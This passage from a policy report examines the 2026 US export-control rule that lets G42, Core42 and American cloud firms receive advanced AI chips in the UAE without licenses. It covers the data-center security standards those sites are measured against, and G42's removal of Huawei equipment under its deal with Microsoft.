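If the approvals lapse, G42 and Core42 can keep running the chips they have, but new shipments will need licenses, to which BIS can attach conditions. Much of the Abu Dhabi campus will receive its chips after April 2027, so its builders should keep working to the strictest conditions they know of, even if no license requires them today.

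### Three shipments

If an Oracle subsidiary in Abu Dhabi orders racks of processors for OpenAI to use at Stargate UAE, the shipment needs no license. Oracle's entry covers the subsidiary, which is the ultimate consignee, and OpenAI has its own entry.

The answer is less certain if Oracle rents the same racks to an Emirati bank. The EAR define the end user as the party abroad that receives and ultimately uses the item. On BIS's older view of cloud computing, a customer who logs in receives a service and not the chips, so Oracle would be the only end user. If customers also counted as end users, the approval would be nearly useless to a cloud company, because few of its customers will ever be on the list. BIS does not settle this in the July rule. A customer with its own racks in a locked cage looks more like an end user than one that rents processors by the hour, and an exporter who knows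 of a locked-cage arrangement should ask BIS before shipping. The exporter should also check the ownership of any joint venture, since the list sets no ownership threshold for subsidiaries.

A supplier still needs a license to provide racks to a state-owned telecom company such as e&. The approval for government agencies excludes state-owned corporations, and Latham & Watkins warns suppliers not to assume that it extends to state-linked businesses. It also excludes contractors, so the supplier would need a license even if a ministry paid for the racks and hired the telecom company to receive and run them. BIS could attach conditions to the license, for example on the Huawei equipment that e& uses elsewhere. The telecom company could instead ask BIS for its own entry, or rent computing power from Core42 or Microsoft, which would leave the chips with an operator that BIS has already approved.

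Suppose Core42 orders racks for a tenant whose parent company is in China. Core42 qualifies as the ultimate consignee until April 6, 2027, but if the tenant will take over the racks, the exemption fails because the tenant is an end user and isn't on the list. The shipment would need a license anyway under Part 744 of the EAR, which contains restrictions based on who will use an item and for what. BIS states that approval under the July rule does not override those restrictions. Covington explains that they require a license for advanced chips destined for any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, so they also cover an Emirati subsidiary of a Chinese company.

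If the tenant instead rents computing power over the internet, Core42 generally needs a license under the November 2026 rule on remote access once its rentals to such customers pass that rule's threshold. Whatever the amount rented, a shipment to Core42 may also need a license if the exporter knows that the chips will train models for Chinese companies and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Knowledge includes having reason to know, so an exporter can't avoid this requirement by not asking about the tenants. A small commercial rental could still be lawful without a license.

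### Duties that remain without a license

Even when a shipment needs no license, the supplier and the operator must screen for parties on the Entity List, keep records and get permission before passing the chips to an unapproved company. Morgan Lewis adds that the EAR still prohibit helping someone else violate them and dealing in goods while aware of a "high probability" of a violation. A Core42 manager who suspects that a customer is acting for a barred Chinese company would risk a violation by ignoring that suspicion.

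These duties cover only part of what the earlier licenses required. Of the five kinds of license condition in G42's documents, Entity List restrictions and record retention largely survive as general law. When a shipment needs no license, the EAR does not require conformity inspections, notifying BIS of noncompliance or computer security monitoring, nor does it ban Chinese equipment in the building or staff from D:5 countries. Other promises may still impose such duties. Microsoft's 2024 agreement with G42 does not depend on a license, and G42 says it applies its Regulated Technology Environment to protect American technology. In April 2026, the State Department promised the UAE continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance" and described that environment as already operational, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint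 Meeting* (2026). The July rule does not repeat that phrase or make the exemption depend on security compliance. If G42 broke such a promise, it would not automatically violate the EAR, and BIS could not fine it for the breach alone.

However, BIS could refuse to extend its approval of G42 and Core42 past the April 2027 deadline. This gives both companies a strong reason to keep their promises, because their record will count if they have to apply again. The approvals for American companies have no such deadline. American regulators and courts can easily act against Microsoft and Oracle, but BIS no longer has a regular chance, with each new license, to ask how they run their Emirati sites.

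The change affects most of the chips G42 expects to receive. Only a "first batch", of unknown size, had reached the company before July, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). A single hall could soon hold some chips that arrived under license conditions and others that did not. An inspector should ask when each rack shipped, under which authorisation, and whether BIS has confirmed in writing which of the older conditions still apply.

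### The dispute over the rule

Critics mainly object that the rule makes it easier for China to use American chips. Eastland and King reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who served in the Trump and Biden administrations, called the UAE "a backdoor for China". Just Security argued that the limits on remote Chinese access to Emirati data centers had been conditions of export licenses, so they disappeared along with the licenses. It added that model weights may become harder to protect from theft because the US government now has less visibility and legal authority.

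The point about remote access was valid in July. For the next four months, a Chinese-owned company could apparently have rented license-free chips from Core42 for ordinary commercial work without anyone needing a license, although BIS may dispute that. The November rule closed most of this gap, and it applies whether or not the chips arrived under a license. It does not address the theft of model weights. That risk depends on staff, networks and buildings, which license conditions used to cover.

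Just Security also found that the UAE appeared to have made no new security commitments in return. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the UAE deserves the new status because it is a military partner and has promised to stop others from diverting or misusing American technology. In the rule, BIS adds that the UAE leads its region in trade controls and that an American export control officer works there with local authorities. These are reasons to trust the UAE, but BIS does not name a new safeguard to replace the license conditions. In a letter published in August by the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026), two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, asked for the text of any agreements on diversion. If such agreements exist and include inspection rights, much of this criticism would no longer apply.

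Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected to the UAE's new status itself. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, she wrote that the UAE is the only A:5 country that belongs to none of the four international groups that coordinate export controls, and that it has long been a hub for smuggling controlled technology. She also cited a Politico report that officials overruled career staff who had warned about diversion to China. Her letter overstates G42's access when it says the company gained license-free access to AI chips and "other sensitive U.S. technology". BIS approved G42 only for advanced computing items and withheld STA, the main benefit of A:5 status.

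Warren and the House Democrats suspect political influence as well. Companies linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency firm that President Trump's sons co-founded. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified that he had not discussed UAE export restrictions with the firm or with the president's family. TNW notes that no one has made a finding of improper conduct.

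Core42 says the new status will strengthen AI security. Its chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). In a discussion summarised in the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership*, he stressed that controls must be "verified" and cover physical, computer and export security. The critics want this too, but object that the July rule does not require G42 or Core42 to let anyone verify the controls.

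McGuire's other objection was that sales to the UAE would worsen the shortage of AI chips in the United States. BIS answers that the UAE has promised to match its investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure. That money can pay for data centers in Texas, but it doesn't increase the number of chips Nvidia can deliver in a given year, so his objection holds for as long as the shortage lasts.

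Just Security warned in July 2026 that the rule would be vulnerable to a change of leadership in Washington and that scrutiny would probably grow if Congress changed hands. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January, three months before the approvals for G42 and Core42 expire.

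## The security standards the buildings and staff must meet

BIS has twice published its view of what makes a foreign data center secure enough for advanced American chips. Both texts belong to its program for validated end users, in which BIS approves a company or site in advance so exporters can ship to it without a license for each delivery. G42, Humain and their American partners got their chips by other routes, so neither text binds their sites directly. But the conditions in their own approvals are mostly secret, so the two texts are a starting point for anyone designing a building in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh.

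### What BIS asked for in 2024 and 2025

BIS opened the program to data centers with a rule in the Federal Register (2024), and expected about ten applications. The rule sets few fixed standards. Applicants describe their own guards, staff policies, networks and suppliers, and officials from four departments (Commerce, Defense, Energy and State) judge whether these are good enough. The host government must also give Washington assurances about the safe use of the technology. If the officials approve, BIS sends a letter with conditions for that applicant. The examples BIS gives include barring people who work for countries of concern and admitting American inspectors. These closely resemble the leaked terms of the license Microsoft reportedly received a month earlier.

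The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was more specific. BIS set out who could qualify and how they had to run their sites in 19 numbered paragraphs in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the EAR.

| Subject | October 2024 rule | Supplement No. 10 (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical security | A description of the measures at each location, "e.g., around the clock monitoring" | "No windows permitted in server core areas"; a roving patrol at all hours, or perimeter sensors with a 15-minute response time |
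| Staff | A "personnel security plan" and policies on employees' access | A vetting plan for everyone with access, and stricter checks for anyone who enters without an escort |
| Suppliers | A plan that "will prevent PRC-origin equipment entering the data-center environment" and keep Chinese vendors out of the supply chain | Proof that the company "has eliminated supply chain dependencies" on certain Chinese products |
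| Reporting | Every six months: chips received, customers and how they use the computing power | Every six months: "a complete facility-specific chip accounting"; notice of any unmet requirement |
| Outside checks | On-site reviews by US officials | BIS audits and a yearly attestation by an accredited assessor |

The two texts differ most on suppliers. The 2024 rule calls for a plan that excludes both Chinese-origin equipment and Chinese vendors, while the supplement's restrictions depend mainly on where a product's maker is headquartered. A network switch that an American company assembles in a Chinese factory would violate a ban on Chinese-origin equipment but could satisfy the supplement. A Chinese chiller or transformer would probably satisfy the supplement too, because it covers only advanced chips, advanced networking equipment and anything on a Federal Communications Commission blacklist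 that includes Huawei. The 2024 rule would probably exclude the chiller because its maker would be a Chinese vendor. However, BIS does not define how far the supply chain or the "data-center environment" extends.

The supplement requires the building to comply with three sections of a Defense Department manual for rooms that hold classified intelligence. An operator can use sensors instead of patrols at the perimeter, but it must keep guards at the entrances around the clock and have testers try to get past the physical barriers. BIS also wanted procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips". A company can do little if its own government seizes the chips, and G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. The main protection against such a seizure is the threat that Washington would stop further shipments.

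The staff rules are based on past employers. For unescorted access, the operator should exclude anyone who has worked for the Chinese government, its military or its intelligence services, or for a party on the Entity List. People who have worked for a company headquartered in China need extra vetting. The same tests apply to every other D:5 country, which makes them awkward in the Gulf. Read literally, they would deny unescorted access to a former teacher at a Lebanese state school, who has an "employment history by a government" in the group, but allow it for a Chinese citizen who had only ever worked for European firms. G42's own policy would keep that Chinese citizen out.

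BIS added rules for the weights of the most advanced models. Operators had to store the weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through each interface. If the permitted rate would still let someone extract the whole model within six months, the interface could offer only narrow functions, such as answering prompts. For a model with one terabyte of weights, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second, less than a busy chatbot service sends to its users.

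Some reporting duties are looser. A company has 30 days to report chips lost or stolen in transit, which is a long time given that a smuggler can fly them out of the country overnight. It must also tell BIS whenever it fails to meet a requirement, but has no deadline for doing so.

The supplement mostly describes a finished data center. Apart from the three sections of the design manual, it says almost nothing about who may build the data center or how to inspect ducts and walls before the builders close them. American agencies require a construction security plan for rooms that will hold classified intelligence, but BIS did not require one in the supplement. A developer could arguably have met the whole standard even if an unvetted crew had laid the cables.

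According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the chips' owner should apply for the approval, even if other companies own the building, guard it and run the computers. An applicant that cannot vouch for everything itself must name those companies and may have to get written assurances from them. At Microsoft's UAE sites, this would mean asking G42 and Khazna to vouch for the security of the buildings.

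### Whether these rules are still law

The compliance date was May 15, 2025, for most of the Diffusion Rule and eight months later for its paragraphs on baseline security, cybersecurity and staff. Two days before the first date, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The rule remained in the regulations long after that. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had only begun to rescind it. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a commercial copy of the regulations, still included the security requirements in late August.

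BIS seems to have repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. Gayed (2026) reports the formal repeal in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter. Morrison Foerster's summary of the November rule is consistent with this, as it describes a return to the earlier license requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The press release on the November rule from BIS (2026) covers remote access and does not mention the Diffusion Rule. Copies of the code from the summer still contain Supplement No. 10, so anyone citing it as law should check the current code first. The data center program itself dates from October 2024, so repealing the Diffusion Rule does not necessarily end it.

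A contractor who cannot obtain the actual conditions can still use the supplement as a design target. But BIS wrote it under President Biden, and the officials who approved the 2025 exports may want something different.

### What "over 100 controls" means

The technical core of the supplement is NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A control is a short statement of something an organisation should do, such as checking visitors' identity or keeping logs. The current edition has more than 1,000 controls, including optional enhancements, and organisations choose a set based on the harm a breach could cause.

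FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, has standard sets of security controls. The strictest, FedRAMP High, contains about 400. BIS required security consistent with FedRAMP High and also named nine controls that a site had to meet. The yearly attestation had to come from a FedRAMP-recognized assessor that had already certified a cloud provider at the High level.

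According to CSIS, G42's documents list over 100 controls from the catalogue that the company adopted voluntarily. This suggests that G42 is working from a recognised standard rather than its own. But "over 100" could mean anything from a quarter of the controls in FedRAMP High to most of them, and the list could leave out every control on suppliers.

Many controls also leave some values for the organisation to set. The control on physical break-in tests, for example, does not specify how often to run them, so a company that tests every five years can truthfully say it has adopted the control, as can one that tests every month. FedRAMP sets many of these values for its applicants, but a company that adopts controls voluntarily can choose easy ones. An outsider therefore needs to see the values as well as the list of controls.

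Under NIST's guide for assessors, they examine documents, interview staff and test the control itself. At a new building, an auditor might start with PE-4, the control that covers physical access to the cables that carry data. The auditor would ask for the final cable drawings, a list of who can open the wiring rooms and dated photographs of any cables now hidden by a ceiling. To test the control, the auditor would pick a cable and follow it from end to end. An unlabelled fiber leaving the server hall would be a serious finding even if nothing appeared to be using it.

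SR-10, a supply-chain control, requires the operator to inspect equipment for tampering. The operator chooses whether to inspect at random, at set intervals or only when it suspects tampering. An operator that chose the last option might never inspect anything. An auditor would want an inspection log with serial numbers, inspectors' names and photographs of the seals, and could check it by picking an installed switch and asking to see its entry.

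Under PS-7, outside firms such as guard companies and cooling contractors must follow the operator's rules on staff and report when someone with a badge leaves. The contracts should contain that duty, but a better test is to compare a contractor's list of people who have left with the dates their badges stopped working. If an electrician left in March and his badge opened a door in May, the control has failed.

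### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

G42 says its Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), which it calls a "gold standard", includes controls "aligned with" American standards, "including NIST SP 800-53 principles". It says it developed these controls under the guidance of the US and UAE governments. Alignment is a weaker claim than a FedRAMP attestation, since a company can align itself with principles without passing an assessment. In its description, G42 names no individual controls and no assessor.

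**Site access.** G42 promises "robust physical and logical access controls", and Semafor describes the buildings as physically locked down. CSIS researchers went inside one site, which gives these claims some outside support, but they published no details of its fences, doors or guards.

**Staff screening.** Semafor reports that G42 thoroughly screens customers, workers and visitors. Neither Semafor nor G42 gives any criteria other than the ban on Chinese nationals, or says how many people have failed, so the claim that screening is thorough rests on G42's word.

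According to Semafor, G42 built its data centers "from the ground up" with hardware made exclusively in Western countries. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the Huawei equipment that G42 says it scrapped, or with Nvidia processors made in Taiwan. It may mean that newer sites use only Western brands.

The computing equipment is also physically separate from every other system, including cameras and cooling, so someone who breaks into a camera through a software flaw should find no route to the servers. An inspector can check this by tracing cables and looking for shared switches, but no outsider has reported doing so. A technician could undo the separation by plugging one laptop into both networks. Separation also does little to keep a site running, because an attacker who shut down the cooling could force the processors to stop without reaching them.

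**Encryption.** Semafor calls G42's encryption "military-level" and identifies the standard as FIPS 140-2. That is the US government's general standard for testing encryption products, and civilian agencies use it too. It has four levels, and Semafor does not say which one G42 meets. FIPS 140-3 has since replaced it, and NIST had set September 2026 as the point after which agencies should use products with only the older certificate in existing systems, not new ones. A builder fitting out the next hall in Abu Dhabi should ask for the newer certificate.

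The encryption is also meant to keep foreign governments, including the US, from reading the data, which is in tension with American oversight. Semafor traces G42's security work partly to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that lets US authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. G42 told CSIS that software from Core42 encrypts everything on its Azure platform in the UAE, so that a foreign government could obtain the data but not read it. This protects Emirati medical records from both the US and Chinese governments. It could also stop an American inspector from seeing what a customer is running, and the inspector would then have to rely on contracts, customer files and the pattern of computing load.

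**Logging.** G42 says it monitors and logs activity continuously, and Semafor reports that G42's systems check for anomalies in real time. These systems could support the load monitoring that G42 described for spotting large training runs. Neither G42 nor Semafor says how long G42 keeps the logs or whether its own administrators can alter them. An auditor would want copies of the logs stored where the site's staff cannot edit them.

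The Emirati ambassador promised audits, and US Defense Department contractors reportedly audit Microsoft's sites. These audits would provide outside evidence if the results were public. G42 promises "auditability" in its description, meaning that someone could audit the site, but does not mention a completed audit there. The company's planned common operating picture would give American partners more to check.

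In April 2026, the State Department described the RTE as operational. This makes G42's account somewhat more credible, since American officials presumably knew more than they published, but it does not show which layers they had tested.

### The visit to a 21-megawatt site

The fullest outside account comes from the American researchers who toured Microsoft's 21 MW site in October 2024. Four of them wrote the CSIS paper: two from CSIS, one from the research institute RAND and one from the Carnegie Endowment. The UAE embassy helped arrange meetings and suggested others, which the delegation could turn down. The UAE government paid for some members' travel, but RAND paid for its own staff and CSIS covered the research and writing from its general funds. According to the paper, the UAE had no input into the text before publication.

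The researchers also spoke to executives at Microsoft and G42 and received G42's documents on its controls. The companies said the site matched normal American commercial standards, and the researchers found no evidence against this.

A tour is a limited test, though. Visitors can see whether a door has a badge reader, but not whether the system still accepts the badge of someone who has left. They cannot check firewall settings by looking at a rack, and the hosts know when they are coming. The visit also took place more than two years ago at a site Microsoft operates, so it is weak evidence about Stargate UAE, which is far larger, has different operators and did not exist at the time.

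### Commercial security against a state

The main doubt raised in the CSIS paper was whether good commercial security is enough. Ordinary data centers protect customers' privacy and keep out criminals, who will usually move on to an easier target. A government that wants one particular model may keep trying for years. It can recruit a technician, tamper with a power supply before delivery or pay a contractor to leave an extra cable in a duct, and a normal audit could miss any of these.

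In 2024, RAND published a scale of five security levels for protecting model weights. A site at level 3 should withstand criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable states, which RAND pictures as roughly a hundred specialists with a year and $10 million to spend on one target. Level 5 should withstand those states' highest-priority operations, with about a thousand people and up to $1 billion. RAND thought that no company could reach level 5 without help from national security agencies. According to CSIS's summary of RAND's work, AI companies and cloud providers fell well short of the security that model weights need.

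Even Supplement No. 10 would probably not have closed this gap. It relied on FedRAMP High, a standard for unclassified data, and the US government has separate, stricter rules for classified data. BIS added useful measures, including limits on how fast model weights can be transferred out, but it did not cover the construction crews or most of the building's equipment. A Gulf site that met every requirement would have been better protected than most commercial data centers but would probably still have fallen short of level 4.

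RAND's criticism applies to American sites too, as G42 could fairly point out. Companies keep valuable models in Virginia and Texas behind similar commercial controls. It would be odd to ask for more in Abu Dhabi only because the building is abroad, but there are other reasons to do so. An American operator can get help from the FBI at home, and American courts have jurisdiction over the guards and contractors. In the UAE, the operator depends on a government that has its own ties to China and whose national security adviser chairs the landlord.

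The standard a site needs also depends on what it holds. If a hall runs only older or openly published models, a thief gains little from copying their weights, and commercial security with careful chip counts and customer checks may be enough. The case for something closer to level 4 is much stronger once OpenAI or another developer puts its best unreleased models there. CSIS argued that if Washington considers the current controls inadequate, it should specify what additional controls are needed and where they apply. Builders need to know this before the design is final, since thicker walls and isolated rooms for model weights are hard to add later.

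## Taking out Huawei equipment under the Microsoft–G42 arrangement

G42's data centers once ran partly on Huawei equipment. G42 removed it under American pressure, which helped the company win a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in April 2024 and, later, access to American chips. Other Gulf operators that need to replace Chinese hardware can learn from the case, but most of the evidence comes from G42 and Microsoft, which both benefited from the arrangement.

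### G42's ties to China and the pressure to cut them

Huawei helped build G42's technology infrastructure, according to New York Times reporting summarised by the Daily Caller News Foundation. G42's Chinese-born chief executive, Peng Xiao, had worked with Huawei before. In 2017, Huawei signed a contract with his Pegasus project (not the Israeli spyware) to develop surveillance technology for police forces. At the time, Xiao ran the AI division of DarkMatter, an Emirati firm that reportedly spied on journalists and activists for the authorities. DarkMatter closed after a scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed much of it.

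G42 also held shares in TikTok's owner, ByteDance, worked with the Chinese genomics company BGI, and ran 42XFund, a $10 billion technology fund with an office in Shanghai. Soliman (2024), in *China, the US, and the battle for Middle Eastern technology*, describes such ties as pragmatic because Chinese companies charged less and were more willing to share intellectual property.

In spring 2023 Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, told Sheikh Tahnoon in Abu Dhabi that the UAE had to choose between American and Chinese technology. This account comes from Nasha Niva's *How the CIA decided*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation published in July 2026. When the sheikh visited the United States that June, officials gave him a list of demands, including an independent audit to confirm that G42 had broken with its Chinese partners, and he agreed. The Decoder reported that Jake Sullivan,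 President Biden's national security adviser, also spoke to the sheikh about G42's work with Huawei. Officials discussed putting G42 on the Entity List.

G42 announced in December 2023 that it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," Xiao told the Financial Times, as Fortune (2023) reported. In *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, still asked the Commerce Secretary to consider adding G42 to the Entity List. A month later, 42XFund said it had sold all its Chinese investments, which Gallagher welcomed, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024).

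### The April 2024 deal

Microsoft announced on April 15, 2024 that it would buy a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion and that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, would join G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure. Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* pointed out that Microsoft would therefore recover much of the money in cloud fees. Axios also reported that G42 would remove Huawei equipment from its systems.

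The Biden administration held up the investment until G42 made several concessions, including the promise on Huawei, according to *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief from FDD, a Washington think tank. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, said openly that the deal was attractive because it would replace Huawei, according to *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment* (Lim, 2024).

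The security promises are in the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement (IGAA), which, despite its name, is between Microsoft and G42. The companies consulted the US and UAE governments while drafting it, but Microsoft does not describe either as a party. The US therefore probably can't enforce the IGAA directly and has to rely on Microsoft to do so.

Neither Microsoft nor G42 has published the text of the agreement. Microsoft's announcement describes its general scope, as does the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The specific limits on G42 come from press reports cited by CSIS. Those reports attribute the limits to the deal as a whole, so they may be in another contract. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described the remedy for a breach in a May 2024 interview with Reuters.

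| Term | Known from | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with American and international laws on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity | Microsoft | What happens if American and Emirati law conflict |
| Binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI | Emirati government | The standards themselves |
| No use of Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance | Press | What counts as surveillance |
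| Microsoft's permission before G42 shares the technology with other governments or militaries | Press | Whether this covers the UAE's own armed forces |
| Financial penalties for a breach, through arbitration in London | Microsoft's president | The amounts, and which breaches count |
| Removal of Huawei equipment | Press | Whether the promise is in the IGAA |

Arbitration in London means Microsoft does not have to sue G42 in the UAE, where the company's chairman is national security adviser, and courts in most countries will enforce an arbitrator's award. But Microsoft would have to start the case, against a company that it partly owns and that buys its cloud services. It might prefer to settle a small breach quietly, in which case the US government might never learn of it.

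The definition of surveillance matters because Presight AI, a G42 subsidiary, sells surveillance technology to police forces. If Presight's products run on Azure, a broad ban would affect its main business, while a narrow one might change little.

Microsoft did not mention Huawei in its announcement. If the promise to remove Huawei equipment is not in the IGAA, Microsoft may have no right to penalise G42 for any found later.

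### What G42 removed and who saw it

G42 told CSIS it had scrapped $1.7–2 billion of Chinese hardware, more than Microsoft invested in the company. G42 acknowledged that much of the hardware had already lost value, so the figure probably reflects the original purchase price and overstates what G42 lost by scrapping it. This makes the removal weaker evidence of G42's commitment but does not reduce the security benefit, since an old switch can leak data as easily as a new one.

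The Wall Street Journal gives a much smaller figure of about $150 million for the Huawei equipment. NEWSru.co.il's *WSJ* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the Journal's investigation, attributes this number to G42. The two figures are compatible if Huawei made less than a tenth of the scrapped hardware. In that case, other Chinese companies made at least $1.5 billion of it, and G42 has not said publicly which ones. Or both figures could describe roughly the same equipment, with the larger being its purchase price and the smaller its value when G42 removed it. An outsider would need the equipment list to tell which explanation is right.

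Microsoft officials told CSIS that their staff had visited G42 facilities and seen Huawei equipment being stripped out and discarded. This is the best public evidence that the removal happened. However, the officials' account is secondhand, and CSIS gives no dates, sites or quantities. Microsoft also had an interest in reporting the removal, because it held a stake in G42 and needed export licenses for its Emirati sites.

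According to Nasha Niva, Xiao promised that Americans could visit the data centers and talk to employees, but no American inspector has published what they saw there. The Chinese newspaper Global Times (环球时报) says in *无孔不入的间谍！美国媒体这篇报道，应引起警觉* (2026) that G42 replaced a batch of Chinese equipment with Cisco products. This is not independent confirmation, because the newspaper was commenting on the Wall Street Journal's report, though it has no reason to flatter Washington.

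### How to remove a supplier's equipment and prove it

Neither G42 nor Microsoft has explained how engineers removed the equipment. An operator normally starts with an inventory and has to decide which makers to include. Section 889 of a US defense law passed in 2018 provides one list. According to GAO, it restricts federal purchases from Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua, and from their subsidiaries and affiliates. The list is useful because it covers surveillance cameras as well as network equipment, but it doesn't name xFusion, a server maker that Huawei sold in 2021. G42 owned shares in xFusion until late 2023, so an inspector should look for xFusion servers too.

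Engineers then compare the purchase records with a scan of the network and a walk through every room. The scan can identify many makers because the first digits of a device's hardware address usually show who made it. It misses anything switched off, and it may not recognise a Chinese component inside another company's device. An outsider should ask for the full list with serial numbers, then pick some old purchase orders and ask where each item went. For G42, only the two totals are public.

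The next problem is replacing the equipment without interrupting service. The operator should first close the accounts that let the old supplier's engineers log in remotely, because this takes little time and reduces the risk before anyone touches the hardware. It can then replace the routers that connect the site to outside networks, followed by the internal switches. Large data centers often connect each rack to two switches, so engineers can replace one while the other carries the traffic. The rack has no backup during the work, so they should do only a few racks at a time, when traffic is low.

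Storage usually takes longest to replace because the data has to be copied. Copying a petabyte (a million gigabytes) over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than nine days, even at full speed. G42 may have avoided replacing some equipment, since systems that moved to Azure no longer needed their old hardware. Outsiders could check the sequence with a log of when each new device took over from an old one, but neither company has released one.

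Before the old equipment leaves, the operator needs to wipe it. Disks contain customers' files, and a switch can hold passwords, encryption keys and a map of the network. NIST's guidelines distinguish between clearing a device with ordinary commands, purging it so that even a laboratory could not recover the data, and destroying it. Overwriting is unreliable on solid-state drives because ordinary commands cannot reach some of their memory, so shredding is safer for sensitive data. The operator should also change every password and key stored on the old equipment, in case someone has already copied them. An outsider would want a wiping or destruction certificate for each serial number in the inventory, but no such certificates are public for G42.

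Someone with no stake in the result should then watch the disposal and check off the serial numbers. Microsoft's staff reportedly saw equipment being discarded, but that doesn't establish whether a recycler destroyed it or a dealer resold it. A resold switch would have left G42 but could end up at another Emirati company that wants to host American chips. The independent auditor that Washington demanded in 2023 would have been a better witness than Microsoft. No audit report is public, and summaries of the Wall Street Journal's investigation don't make clear whether the audit took place.

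The last step is to look for what the removal missed. A firewall may still let in the old supplier's support staff, and Huawei's management software can run on an American server. A technician fixing an urgent failure may install a Huawei spare left in the storeroom, and maintenance contracts may renew automatically. The operator can record all outgoing connections for several weeks and investigate any attempt to reach the old supplier. It should also get written confirmation that the contracts have ended. An outsider could review these records and inspect the storerooms unannounced. G42 and Microsoft have published nothing about such a search.

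The removal covers the operator's own sites but not the telecom networks around them, where Huawei equipment may remain. Even the US government finds it hard to avoid all business partners that use Huawei equipment. According to Flatley (2024), the Pentagon said it could not comply with the law that bars it from contracting with such companies, and it sought an exemption. A more realistic standard for a Gulf campus would allow no barred equipment in the server halls or on any network connected to them, and require a written list of exceptions elsewhere.

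### Whether G42 has separated from China

The dispute over G42's ties to China also covers its investments. A senior G42 representative told CSIS that in November 2023 the company had "willingly" sold its passive stakes in ByteDance, xFusion and Honor, a phone maker that Huawei used to own. But Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that G42's Chinese holdings had gone to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company that G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, also oversees. He therefore still had authority over the shares after G42 gave up ownership. CSIS concluded that this looked more like a reorganisation than a true divestment.

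CSIS also notes that Lunate offers an index fund with more than half its money in Alibaba, Meituan and Xiaomi. This is weaker evidence than the ByteDance stake, because investors around the world buy such funds without gaining access to technology. If Lunate still owns the ByteDance stake, G42's chairman oversees an investment in a Chinese company that needs a lot of AI computing power. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, an important part of ByteDance's business, from its November 2026 rule on remote access, so some rentals to ByteDance might be lawful. An auditor should therefore check whether G42 rents computing power to any company in Lunate's portfolio.

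Beijing had retaliated when other countries removed Chinese equipment, but by early 2025 it had not complained publicly about G42. The CSIS researchers thought this could point to a quiet agreement with the UAE. That remains possible, but the silence alone is poor evidence for it. It could also be explained by China's large trade relationship with the UAE, the age of much of the hardware, and Huawei's other customers in the country. Huawei was also trying hard to regain influence. A senior Microsoft representative told CSIS that Huawei was exploiting American delays in approving chips "to the extreme", and Huawei was a top sponsor of Dubai's main technology fair in October 2024.

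In July 2026 the Chinese newspaper 环球时报 (Global Times) criticised the removal of Huawei equipment, blaming Washington rather than Abu Dhabi and calling national security an American pretext for unfair competition. It also said that American intelligence had found only normal business between G42 and China, but other summaries of the investigation contradict this.

According to the investigation, the CIA sent Jonny Gannon to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to judge whether G42 could be trusted with American technology. He also became a go-between who, when American intelligence contradicted Xiao's promises, hinted at the problem to G42 or Emirati officials so they could deal with it, according to NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path*. Nasha Niva reports that the problems soon disappeared.

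These hints may have sped up the clean-up, but they made the results harder to judge. A company that knows what investigators have found can fix the problem or hide it better, and outsiders may not be able to tell which it has done. An inspector can reasonably tell an operator about a fault that needs repair, but should then check other rooms and records without warning.

The Biden administration was divided over Gannon's role. His critics said he had grown too close to Emirati leaders and had helped Washington ignore signs of continuing ties between G42 and China, according to NEWSru.co.il. Supporters of cooperation feared that shutting the UAE out would push it toward Beijing, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*. Those on the National Security Council tended to distrust the CIA's analysts and asked Gannon for his personal opinion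 instead, Nasha Niva reports. All three accounts rely on the same Wall Street Journal investigation, so they do not confirm each other.

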